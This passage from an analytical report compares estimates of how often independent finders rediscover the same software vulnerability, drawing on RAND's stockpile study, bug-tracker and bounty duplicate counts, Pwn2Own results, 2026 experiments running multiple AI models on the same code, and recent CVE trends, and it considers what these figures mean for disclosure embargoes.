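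A third line of research measures how long flaws stay in the code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used the change histories of 11 open-source projects to estimate when programmers introduced each flaw, and checked the method on 1,171 flaws of known origin. Flaws lasted an average of about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The average for the Linux kernel was 4.7 years, close to the roughly five years that the developer Cook found (codeblog, 2016) in a separate count of 556 flaws.

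| Study | Start of the lifespan | End of the lifespan | Flaws covered | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | Someone describes it in public | 127 from one stockpile, half of them still secret | 6.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Bilge and Dumitras | An attack first appears | The flaw becomes public | 18 that attackers had used | 10 months | 8 months |
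| Alexopoulos and colleagues | A programmer adds the flaw | A programmer fixes it | 5,436 in open-source projects | 4.1 years | 3 years |

The time a flaw spends in the code is a poor guide to collisions, because most of that time may pass before anyone finds the flaw. Two people can find a ten-year-old flaw in the same week. The averages for code and for BUSBY's stockpile are both several years, but that similarity is not evidence that either average is a good guide to rediscovery.

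### The decision to keep or disclose

RAND published its study in March 2017, just after WikiLeaks exposed what appeared to be part of the CIA's hacking tools. The US government's review process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, had become public in 2014. Michael Daniel, one of its architects, told CyberScoop that officials had built it with a bias towards disclosure, aware that "anything we could discover, someone else might also discover".

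The collision rate was one of several considerations Daniel had published as White House cybersecurity coordinator. Others were how much critical infrastructure relies on the software, how badly the agencies need the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and whether they would notice if someone else were using the flaw. He also asked whether an agency could use a flaw briefly before disclosing it. RAND's table suggests this compromise is less safe than it sounds, since a flaw was most likely to become public in its first year.

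RAND's numbers seemed to weaken the case for disclosure. Its press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), said that with such long lives and low collision rates, stockpiling might be "a reasonable option" for those who both defend systems and attack them. Ablon explained there that disclosing a flaw strengthens one's own defense if an adversary already knows of it, because the vendor will fix it. Otherwise, disclosure lets the adversary protect themselves while keeping their own secret flaws in reserve. That reasoning depends on how often adversaries find the same flaws, but RAND measured how often flaws become public. The vendor usually fixes a flaw once it is public, and the danger starts to shrink, while a flaw that an adversary finds and keeps secret leaves everyone exposed for as long as it lasts.

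A long life also supports stockpiling less than it appears to, because it gives rivals more time to find the same flaw. Suppose, using an invented ratio, that a rival finds flaws at a fifth of the rate at which they become public, and that both rates are constant. The rival will then find one flaw in six before it becomes public, by the same arithmetic as in the race between attackers and defenders, whether the average flaw lasts seven years or seven months. Nobody outside the agencies can estimate the real ratio from RAND's data, and the agencies see only part of what their rivals hold.

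Thieves can also steal a flaw instead of discovering it themselves, a risk the study does not address. Lawfare raised it at the time, citing the WikiLeaks material and an earlier theft of hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The chance of theft depends on how well the owner guards the stockpile, so a low collision rate does not reduce it.

Long lifespans also support partial disclosure. Ablon and Bogart reasoned that if flaws last for years, an agency needs only a few for each product and could give similar ones to the vendor, provided the fixes did not expose those it kept. Users would face fewer flaws, and the agency would keep its access. Disclosing similar flaws is risky, though, because bug hunters tend to crowd into any part of a program where someone has just reported one.

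RAND's data end in March 2016, long before AI models could search large programs for vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart suggested repeating the analysis on similar data after about ten years, partly to see whether bug bounties had shortened the lives of exploits. Their yearly figures already varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points around a median of 5.8%. A new search tool could make a year far worse for a stockpile's owner because it can expose many flaws at once. Any agency that held one of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2026 could no longer use it on machines that had installed the update.

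## Duplicate finds in bug trackers, bounty programmes and contests

Someone who stockpiles vulnerabilities seldom learns that a rival has found the same flaw. A vendor is more likely to learn of a second find, because some finders report the flaw to it. The vendor usually marks the later report as a duplicate, and researchers have used these marks to estimate collision rates.

Nearly all duplicate reports arrive between the first report and the fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw once a patch is out. This is roughly the period an embargo covers. A vendor that fixes flaws within a week will therefore record few duplicates, even if its flaws are easy to find.

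### The first counts

Ozment took his evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and 14 of these (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. People who share a credit may have worked together, so Ozment looked for a statement of independence in the finders' own reports or asked them by email. He thought 7.7% was probably too low because Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

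The 7.7% was not measured over a fixed period. Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months, but it took three months or longer for eight of the 14 flaws, which gave other people more time to find them. In the five cases where Ozment could date the second report, it came between six days and about two years after the first.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, later produced larger records. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined the Chrome and Firefox bounties in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Each programme had cost a little under $600,000 over three years. Herr and colleagues report that the study calculated a mean rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chrome and had only anecdotal evidence that Firefox's was similar.

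### The Harvard count and its corrections

Herr, Schneier and Morris made rediscovery their main question. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco talked to them but did not share records, so the researchers used data on Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They circulated a draft on March 7, 2017, days before RAND published its study, and released the finished paper in July. They examined more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that 15% to 20% are found at least twice within a year. They reported 60-day rates of 12.57% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android, with Android reaching 20% within 90 days. The yearly rate for all four projects combined peaked at 19.6% in 2016.

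The Chrome figures were wrong. The team had used labels in the project's bug tracker to count 468 flaws with duplicates among 3,397. Many of those labels came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which files a report when Chrome crashes. One flaw can cause many different crashes, so ClusterFuzz often reported the same flaw several times. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) found that in most of the cases it checked, one fuzzer had hit the same bug repeatedly. A second post estimated that only about 45 of the duplicates were real, a rate of 1.3%. That is probably too low, because it counts only duplicates with CVE numbers but divides by all 3,397 records, including those without one.

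Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake on July 27. That month, in his talk with Ablon, Herr presented a quick recount that found duplicates for 108 of 1,739 Chrome flaws, or 6.2%. For the October revision, the team checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and included only high-severity and critical flaws in the stable release, the version that ordinary users run. Reports now counted as duplicates only if they came from different parties, such as ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher, so two ClusterFuzz reports did not qualify.

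One flaw that met the test reached Google from a researcher known as SkyLined on February 3, 2011, and from a Microsoft employee 11 days later. Another flaw lost both its apparent duplicates, because one concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other. These are the October results:

| Software | Period | Flaws examined | Flaws with a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
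| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revised Chrome rate is 6.9% within one month and 9.5% within three, which rules out the July figure of 12.57% within 60 days. The true 60-day rate should lie between the two revised figures, making it seven to ten times the 1% that RAND's yearly rate implies for 60 days. The July figure was thirteen times that 1%. The highest yearly rate for all four products also fell, from 19.6% to 16.3%.

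The Android total did not change, but its time windows are approximate because Google supplied the dates only by month. The July paper gives 13.9% as the share within 60 days, while the October paper gives it as the share within one month. CyberSecPolitics also objected that almost all the Android collisions it examined were in Stagefright, the part of the system that reads media files, where researchers were finding bugs with fuzzers. It added that one CVE number sometimes covers several bugs, so finds of different bugs can look like a collision.

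Herr and colleagues answered that only one of the seven original Stagefright bugs was in their data, and that different people had independently found several related bugs. Outsiders can't fully check this, because some of the records are in an internal Google database. Duplicates found with fuzzers still count as collisions, and attackers can use fuzzers too. But if most of Android's duplicates came from a rush to search one component, 20% is a poor guide to other software, or even to Android in a year without such a rush.

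The OpenSSL figure is too uncertain to use because names joined by "&" in the project's records counted as independent finders, while names joined by "and" counted as collaborators. The two duplicates also don't include Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014, because the project credited only one team.

Some flaws had several duplicate reports, and one had 11. About 20% of the Chrome flaws with any duplicate had more than one. If every flaw had been equally likely to be reported again, the share would have been only about 6%. For Android, the figures are about 30% and 12%. Some flaws must therefore have been much easier to find than others or have stayed open much longer, which supports the argument that a flaw somebody has already found is easier to find than the average one.

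Other errors affect the count in both directions. Vendors often fail to record a duplicate when their own staff had already found the flaw, which lowers the count. But some bounty hunters submit one flaw under several names, and some second finds are not fully independent, so the count can also be too high.

### Whether a third of zero-days were rediscoveries

The July paper also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier withdrew this claim and explained how they had calculated it. They took a Columbia University estimate that the National Security Agency (NSA) held between 50 and 250 flaws in a given year, applied their rediscovery rate, and halved the result to allow for finds that were unusable or made by friendly or neutral parties.

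A secret stockpile of 250 flaws with a collision rate of 20% would lead to 25 hostile rediscoveries a year, which would be a third of the total if defenders detected 75 zero-days a year. With 50 flaws and a rate of 15%, there would be about four. RAND's yearly rate gives between one and seven. The number depends mostly on the size of the stockpile and which collision rate applies to it.

Even the figure of 25 is a count of finds, which would make up a third of detected zero-days only if every one led to an attack that somebody noticed. The rate also came from browsers, phones and a library, and an agency may look for different flaws. Herr and Schneier conceded that there is no systematic public account of which flaws interest intelligence agencies. They called the calculation at best a thought experiment and said they should not have presented it in the abstract as anything more. The October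 version omits the calculation.

The October paper mentions one piece of direct evidence, the Shadow Brokers leak of NSA tools, which included five serious flaws. Someone had already found one of them in use and patched it. That is 20%, but five is a very small sample, and nobody outside the agency knows how well these flaws represent its holdings.

In July, Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as the paper found, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or review them more strictly. A lower rate weakens that argument but doesn't refute it.

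### Which flaws people find again

Atefi and colleagues studied a longer record, covering Chromium from 2008 and Firefox from 2012, both until September 2022. They used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find, and compared stable releases with development releases, which mainly testers and bug hunters use.

| Release | Outside reporters | Average fix time | Flaws found again |
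|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 days | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 days | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 days | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 days | 12.4% |

A raw rediscovery rate is a poor measure of how hard flaws are to find, because it also depends on how many people are looking and for how long. Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and flaws in them stayed open more than six times as long, but the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, because testing during development removes many of the easy ones.

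The Chromium comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, so an extra two months adds fewer of them than the number of days suggests. Firefox offers a fairer comparison because multiplying reporters by days gives almost the same total for both kinds of release, and the rate for stable releases is still a quarter lower. Neither comparison measures how hard each person searched.

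The 2023 study's forerunner, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), covered only Chromium and found that about 10% of the reported flaws had been rediscovered. In both studies, critical Chromium flaws were rediscovered more often than less severe ones, but the studies disagree about most other characteristics. Of the components compared, the browser's JavaScript component had the highest rediscovery rate in 2021, while its user interface did in 2023. The type of programming error most often rediscovered also changed. These rankings seem too unstable to guide decisions about individual flaws, since they changed even though the studies share much of their data.

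The higher duplicate rate for critical browser flaws may reflect rewards as much as difficulty, since both browsers' bounty programmes pay more for severe flaws and so attract more people to look for them. Herr and colleagues report the opposite pattern at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, where 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier and 25.8% in the third. A vendor should therefore check its own records before assuming that severe flaws are unlikely to be rediscovered because they are hard to find.

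Neither study shows how closely these finds match those of attackers. The 2021 study identified 170 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited, mainly by searching the tracker's comments for phrases such as "zero day". The 2023 study covered more reports but identified only 37, starting from CISA's list of exploited flaws and adding to it through similar searches. The most common error among the exploited flaws was poor resource management in the first study and writing or reading outside a memory buffer in the second. All 37 flaws in the second study affected stable releases, so the figures for stable releases are the better guide for embargoes.

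### Collisions at Pwn2Own

Bounty hunters have a reason to report quickly, because usually only the first report earns the full reward. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest where researchers attack current products on stage, contestants keep their flaws secret until the event because they earn less if someone else already knew of the flaw. In Berlin in May 2026, the first team to break into OpenAI's coding tool Codex won $40,000, while a researcher whose bug OpenAI already knew about received $10,000.

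Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reported 47 unique zero-days over three days. The daily results list 36 working demonstrations, 10 of which involved a collision:

| Target | Working demonstrations | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and Nvidia software | 23 | 9 |
| Operating systems, a browser and business software | 13 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 10 |

In three of the ten, the flaw matched one from an earlier attempt. In the other seven, Childs and the later daily reports describe the flaw as previously known or disclosed. All three demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude Code collided, while five contestants or teams broke into Windows 11 without a collision. Claude Code is a young product, and Ozment had expected several people to find the most obvious flaws in new software. The Windows results fit the view that an old and very large system still has enough flaws for people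 to find different ones. With so few attempts on each product, chance could also explain part of the difference.

The 28% of demonstrations with a collision can't be converted into a 90-day rate, because contestants don't say how long they have held their flaws and an attack that chains several flaws has several chances to collide. Childs reported two partial collisions on the second day, in each of which only one flaw in the attack matched an earlier attempt. Contestants could also search with AI by then, so the results can't serve as a baseline for human search. They do show that a finder's silence gives limited protection. Without the contest, some of these flaws might never have appeared in a count of duplicates.

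### From 0.87% to 20% in 90 days

Android's 20% is 23 times RAND's 0.87%, though both figures cover roughly 90 days. Herr and Schneier (2017) pointed out in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that RAND asked how often the public finds a flaw that a private group is hiding, while the Harvard team asked how often any two parties report the same flaw.

The estimates are easier to compare when the first finder, the second finder and the flaw's age appear side by side. Two further estimates come from adding up the weekly chances on the curves that Atefi and colleagues fitted for stable releases. These are rough because the published curves are rounded.

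| Data | First finder | Second finder | Chance in about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, flaws of all ages | A private group | Anyone whose find becomes public | 0.87% |
| RAND, first year after discovery | A private group | Anyone whose find becomes public | 5.6% |
| Firefox, from the fitted curve | Anyone who reports | Anyone else who reports | about 8% |
| Chrome, October 2017 count | Anyone who reports | Anyone else who reports | 9.5% |
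| Chromium, from the fitted curve | Anyone who reports | Anyone else who reports | about 10% |
| Android | Anyone who reports | Anyone else who reports | about 20% |

RAND's method of calculation accounts for more than half of the gap, measured in multiples. Using only the first year after discovery raises RAND's figure more than sixfold, to 5.6%. Chrome's 9.5% is 1.7 times that, and Android's 20% is about twice Chrome's.

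Several differences could explain the rise from 5.6% to 9.5%. BUSBY kept only flaws it judged worth exploiting, while bug trackers also contain crashes that look severe but that nobody may ever turn into an attack. RAND also dates second finds later than the trackers do. Browser vendors constantly run fuzzers and pay outsiders to search, so more people are likely to find the same flaw. The further rise from Chrome to Android is probably due largely to the many researchers who rushed to study Stagefright.

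Different definitions of a duplicate could have produced almost as wide a range by themselves. Estimates of Chrome's total rate ran from 1.3% in CyberSecPolitics to 13.8% in the July paper, both from the same 3,397 records. Counting reports instead of flaws changes the result again. The Chromium tracker that Atefi and colleagues used holds about 18 duplicate reports for every 100 originals, partly because some flaws have several duplicates.

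CyberSecPolitics argued that RAND's collision rate of about 5% a year matches what experienced vulnerability researchers expect, and that 20% would seem wrong to them. Their experience deserves some weight, but people who keep flaws private seldom learn who else has found them, so they would tend to underestimate collisions.

The browser figures of about 8% to 10% in 90 days best fit an embargo on widely used software, because the 90 days start when someone reports a flaw, as an embargo does, and the flaw is usually a recent find. RAND's 0.87% would be badly misleading here because it includes flaws that had already survived for years. Android's 20% is a reasonable warning for a product that many researchers have just started to search.

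Most of the collision risk for browser flaws comes early. Chrome's collision rate was 6.9% within one month and 9.5% within three, so publishing after 30 days instead of 90 would have avoided fewer than three collisions per hundred flaws.

These rates leave out the finders an embargo is meant to guard against. In her talk with Herr, Ablon divided searchers into "blue" groups such as governments and their contractors, "red" groups such as their adversaries and criminals, and public searchers such as vendors and bounty hunters. The risk of an embargo depends on how often red groups find what public searchers have reported, which neither RAND's data nor the trackers measure. Some of the browser duplicates also come from the vendor's own staff or fuzzers, whose finds put nobody at risk. The rate for red groups could therefore be well below 10%, or above it if they search the same code harder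 than the people who report bugs.

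## Experiments that set several AI models on the same code

A bug tracker records a collision only if the second finder reports the flaw, which attackers don't do. Researchers can avoid this problem with AI models by giving several of them the same version of the code, keeping everything each one reports, and counting the matches. They can also run one model repeatedly from a fresh start, which is impossible with a person who remembers the last search. These experiments measure overlap that earlier studies had to infer from credits and duplicate reports.

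These experiments estimate the chance of overlap per search, but they don't measure time. Converting that chance into a collision rate for a 90-day embargo would also require an estimate of how many people search the code in that period.

### Ten cheap models and 95 known flaws

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rediscovery. It comes from AISLE, a company that develops a commercial AI vulnerability scanner, and tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had already found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. Five of the models have downloadable weights, and the other five are budget models from OpenAI and Google.

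For each flaw, the model received between one and seven files to examine, including the vulnerable one, but no description of the flaw. Several rounds of automated review discarded its weak reports, and a larger model compared the rest with the CVE record. A report counted as a rediscovery only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Each model made four passes over every flaw, and four more with a short briefing on what the component does and where untrusted data enters it. The test took 7,600 passes in total.

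The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes, both with and without the briefing. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 with it and 36 without. A single pass found on average 68% as many flaws as four passes, so someone who scans once and finds nothing may still have missed flaws that more passes would find. With the briefing, all the models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Without it, the counts were 22 and 16.

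The programming language made a large difference. These are the results after four passes with the briefing:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Found by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 24 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 28 | 9 |

JavaScript and PHP, the languages of the web applications in the test, account for 18 of the 21 flaws that every model found. The gap between these languages and C persists even for the same kind of flaw. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each error in checking permissions in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that this is because the place where untrusted data enters a web application is usually visible in the files the model received, while a flaw in C may depend on conditions that build up over many function calls elsewhere.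 If the pattern holds, someone who reports a flaw in a web application should expect a collision sooner than someone who reports one in OpenSSL, given equal numbers of searchers.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tested AI models on 77 challenges built around known vulnerabilities. The best model made the program crash in 60 of them, and no model did so in 13.

### How far one find predicts another

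The totals from HoF-Bench are enough to estimate the chance of a collision between two models. With the briefing, the ten models made 514 finds out of a possible 950, so the average model found 54% of the flaws. The chance of a collision is the probability that, for one of those 514 finds picked at random, a second model picked from the other nine found the same flaw.

The 21 flaws that every model found account for 210 of the finds, and for those the answer is always yes. The other 304 finds fall on 63 flaws that some models found and others missed. Overlap is lowest if the finds are spread as evenly as possible, at about five models per flaw. In that case, the second model shares 43% of them, and the overall chance is

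(210 × 1 + 304 × 0.43) / 514 = 0.66

If the finds are very uneven, with most of the 63 flaws found by either one model or nine, the chance could approach 88%. Knowing that one model has found a flaw therefore raises the chance that another finds it from 54% to somewhere between 66% and 88%. This is measured evidence of the selection effect described earlier.

The effect is stronger for single passes. One pass found about 36% of the flaws on average. But of the flaws a model found in any of its four passes, 38% turned up in all four. Based on this figure and the other published averages, a second pass by the same model would repeat roughly 70% to 77% of the first pass's finds.

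Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured the effect by grouping bugs by how easily one model found them. They used 2,457 bugs, mostly outside security, that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, and ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the code from before the fixes. Other models found 5% of the bugs that all nine runs had missed and 87% of those that every run had found. Choosing at random among bugs of the same type would have given 12% to 17%.

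A finder could judge how long a flaw is likely to stay secret by how often repeated runs of the same search find it. Other people's models will probably also find a flaw that turns up in every run, but if it appeared in only one run out of nine, the finder probably has longer before someone else finds it.

The same study suggests that AI searchers collide with each other more than with people. Even among bugs of one type, two runs of Luna typically overlapped 6.3 times as much as a run did with the maintainers' fixes. Duplicate rates from when people and fuzzers did the searching may therefore be too low for flaws that AI finds. The comparison is indirect because the maintainers' list shows only what they chose to fix, and they may have known of other bugs. Paina and colleagues also found that the models' output fits a statistical model with a stable core of bugs that most runs find and an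 unlimited number of rare ones, much like the earlier example of a program with 10 easy bugs and 990 hard ones.

### Six flaws from Mythos

The rediscovery rate was much lower for some of the flaws that made Anthropic's Mythos Preview famous. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three other models on six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg that public evidence ties to Mythos Preview. They gave each model the right file and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025, so the model tested was probably older and weaker.

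Most failed attempts still produced a report. The models settled early on some other suspicious piece of code in the same file and described a plausible flaw there. One of these reports described a real flaw. GPT-5.5 was working on one FFmpeg flaw when it found another of the six, which is in the same file.

GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, finding the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and an FFmpeg flaw in two of three. For each of these finds, another attempt by the same model at the same flaw succeeds 80% of the time on average, compared with 28% over all six flaws. The Claude model's only find was the FreeBSD flaw, which GPT-5.5 found every time, and it would repeat only 20% of GPT-5.5's finds. These numbers rest on six successes and are only illustrative, but they fit the expectation that a stronger model will usually find whatever a weak one finds, so the user of a weak model has the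 least reason to count on secrecy.

The contrast with HoF-Bench is smaller than it looks, because all six of these flaws are in C, and the median model in AISLE's test found only 31% of the C flaws even with four passes.

### Flaws that were not yet public

Both of these security tests used published flaws, which a model may remember from its training data. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) avoided much of that problem by searching for unpublished flaws in a working product, a program that passes requests to AI services. They tested 24 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model read files and use tools. Each combination searched about 150 source files twice. A finding counted only if the same model confirmed it on a second look, a different model confirmed it on review, and a working demonstration reproduced the flaw.

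The searches turned up 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination found 160 of them in two runs, or 60%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde measure the overlap between two runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws both runs found divided by the number found by at least one. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. The index is lower than the collision chance, which is the share of one run's flaws that the other also finds. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, found 105 flaws in one run and 106 in the other, with 81 in common. The index is 81/130, or 0.62, but the second run repeated 77% of the first run's flaws. For the median combination, that share was about two thirds, although an average run found only 26% of the 265 flaws.

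Of the 265 flaws, 38 (14%) had only one finder among the 24 combinations. Together, the combinations made 2,220 finds over their two runs each, and those 38 were only 1.7% of the total. In the other 98% of finds, at least one other combination had found the same flaw. The share is lower among finds because a flaw with 20 finders counts once among the flaws and 20 times among the finds. The 1.7% figure is the relevant one for someone who holds a flaw and is deciding whether to wait.

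The animal-counting method described earlier underestimates the number of flaws in these data. From Luna's two runs, it estimates a total of 137, about half the number that all the combinations found together.

### When repeated reports are wrong

For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small web applications. Their employer, Snyk, sells a conventional scanner, which applies fixed rules and gives the same output every time. Of the 158 model findings that Snyk's scanner also flags, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

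Some of those 161 were false alarms, and some of these appeared in every run. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database attack through a function that prints its input and never contacts a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar attack that Snyk's scanner had missed and that is probably real. A vendor who receives the same AI-written report from several people therefore can't assume it is correct because they agree, since the models may all have made the same mistake.

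Repeatability also depends on the task. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, and that some models' results were close to a coin flip.

### Seven models in the Windows kernel

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave the models far less help. Seven models searched 12 components of a December 2025 version of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code or any indication of where a flaw might be. Each model worked on each component for about a day on average, and each report had to include a program that crashed Windows.

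The models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 described valid flaws that the same model had not already reported. GPT-6 Sol submitted 116 of these and GPT-6 Luna submitted 4. The overlap figures cover the 110 findings that still crashed a Windows version from September 2026. These findings describe 70 distinct flaws, and more than one model found 16 of them.

Overlap is again higher when counted by finding instead of by flaw. Of the 110 findings, 54 were flaws that only one model found. The other 56, or 51%, were matched by at least one of the six remaining models. Based on the published counts, the chance that a particular second model matched a finding is between 22% and 31%, well below the figures from the other experiments. One reason may be that Microsoft had nine months to fix the flaws that others found, which probably removed many of the easy ones before the count.

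The models looked in the same places. Of the 248 findings, 186 were in three components that read disk formats. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings, another model had already inspected the function containing the flaw but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models had opened the function early in their searches, but only GLM 5.3 found the flaw, much later. These near misses suggest that more models would have found some of these flaws if they had searched longer or tried again.

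The study also gives a rare measure of how often other people find the same flaws as the models. The models made 64 findings serious enough to let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. By September, Microsoft's updates had fixed the exact defect reported in 48 of them, or 75%. Somebody else had therefore found those flaws too, though Microsoft may have known of some before December, and a flaw that two models found counts twice. Microsoft fixed 228 known flaws in these components during the nine months, but the fixes for only 58 of them blocked any of the models' attacks, so all seven models missed most of the flaws that others found.

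### What could distort the figures

An AI scanner had already found every flaw in HoF-Bench, and the test used a simplified version of the approach taken by the scanner's maker. Both choices raise the overlap. Using AI-found flaws is reasonable for studying embargoes on such flaws, but the rates would probably be lower for flaws that people found by hand. All ten models also shared one set of prompts and one review process, whereas real searchers use a variety of tools. However, the test left out the most capable models, which would probably have found more.

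Training data could also increase the overlap, since a model that has read about a flaw may recognize it. Simecek and colleagues can't rule this out. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of Microsoft's fixes with those of the models' training data and concluded that at most 27 of the 248 findings could have come from a published fix. Memorization can't be the main reason for the overlap, because repeated runs also agreed on about two thirds of their findings in the product whose flaws were unpublished.

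AISLE benefits commercially if AI scanning looks powerful, while Snyk benefits if AI models look unreliable next to its rule-based scanner. Snyk used its scanner's output as the answer key for its test, so the scanner scored 100%. The test also gave models credit for naming the right type of flaw in the wrong place. AISLE chose which of its finds to include, but it has released the data and raw results so others can check them. Both companies' data show that some flaws turn up in nearly every run, so neither company's bias is likely to explain that finding.

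### Finding a flaw again with a hint

A different objection is that rediscovery tests measure the wrong skill. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) wrote *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* about bugonomics, their term for the costs and incentives of finding, proving and fixing bugs. They argue that once someone knows the affected component or the kind of flaw, most of the search is over. A model may recognize a flaw as soon as it is given the right files, yet need many failed runs to find it unaided. Their example is a flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD. The successful run cost under $50, but the whole campaign of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

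The figures are at least consistent with this argument:

| Experiment | What the searcher received | Second searcher | Share of finds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simecek and colleagues | One to seven files, including the vulnerable one | Another model, four passes | 66–88% |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Files that a simple program had picked out | The same model again | About 67% |
| Paina and colleagues | Every source file, in small groups | The same model again | 57–63% |
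| Kim and colleagues | The name of the component | Another model | 22–31% |

Overlap falls as the searcher gets less help, but the code also differs from row to row, and the Windows kernel is a hard target. The table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to less help and how much to the different code.

Cheap search weakens the objection, because an attacker who doesn't know which file to examine can examine them all. When Paina and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to audit whole projects, it found under 1% of the known bugs. When they led it through every file in small groups, it found 7.6%, and the search of all 20 projects cost $15. An attacker without a hint would still have to sort through the results, which in that search came to 2,774 reports. But an attacker who only wants a way into a system can use any working flaw among them, so the embargoed one has no special value.

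The tests that name the file are a good guide to what an attacker with a hint could do. The hint may come from a maintainer who commits a fix to a public code repository before announcing it, or from a vendor that says which component an upcoming update will repair. That attacker starts about where AISLE's models did. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models rediscovered 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, less than a dollar per flaw. The attacker would still have to pick the right report out of several and turn it into an exploit, but an embargo offers little protection once the file is known.

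Old fixes can serve as hints too. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned 2,710 published security fixes into 1,033 rules for finding similar mistakes elsewhere. They applied the rules to 14 programs, and running the code produced evidence, such as a crash, for 644 of the resulting findings. Publishing one fix can therefore shorten the time that a similar flaw in another vendor's product stays secret, even if nobody has mentioned that product.

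## What vulnerability records show since AI joined the search

The experiments measure how much two searches overlap, but the collision rate during an embargo also depends on how many people are searching and how long a flaw stays unfixed. Public records give some information about both. In the broadest analysis so far, Lbath and colleagues examined the 304,028 CVE records that appeared between 2018 and October 2026, along with public dates for fixes, exploit code and attacks.

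The number of CVE records shows how quickly people are finding and publishing flaws, but not how often different people find the same one, because each record describes one flaw no matter how many people found it.

### More flaws and more finders

From January to October 2026, vendors and researchers published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties such as bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. Third-party records had been growing faster since 2022, and from this reversal Lbath and colleagues infer that AI search has so far helped the owners of code most.

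AI's contribution to the rise is uncertain because few records name the tool used to find the vulnerability. An AI system appears as the finder in 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is under 3% of the 2026 records, though the true share found with AI must be higher.

The number of people finding flaws also rose. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, but they credit 10,326 different people and teams, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. If 2.6 times as many equally skilled people searched the same code, a 10% chance of a collision within 90 days would rise to 24% under the constant-rate formula. This is only an illustration, because the newcomers may be searching different code, and the credits don't measure how hard anyone searched or include attackers.

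The share of records with a severity rating of Critical or High rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Finders also reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase reflects the overall rise in reports, but the share of old bugs also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most of the Linux kernel's bugs but only 2% to 3% of bugs in other software, so the age findings cover a small part of all software.

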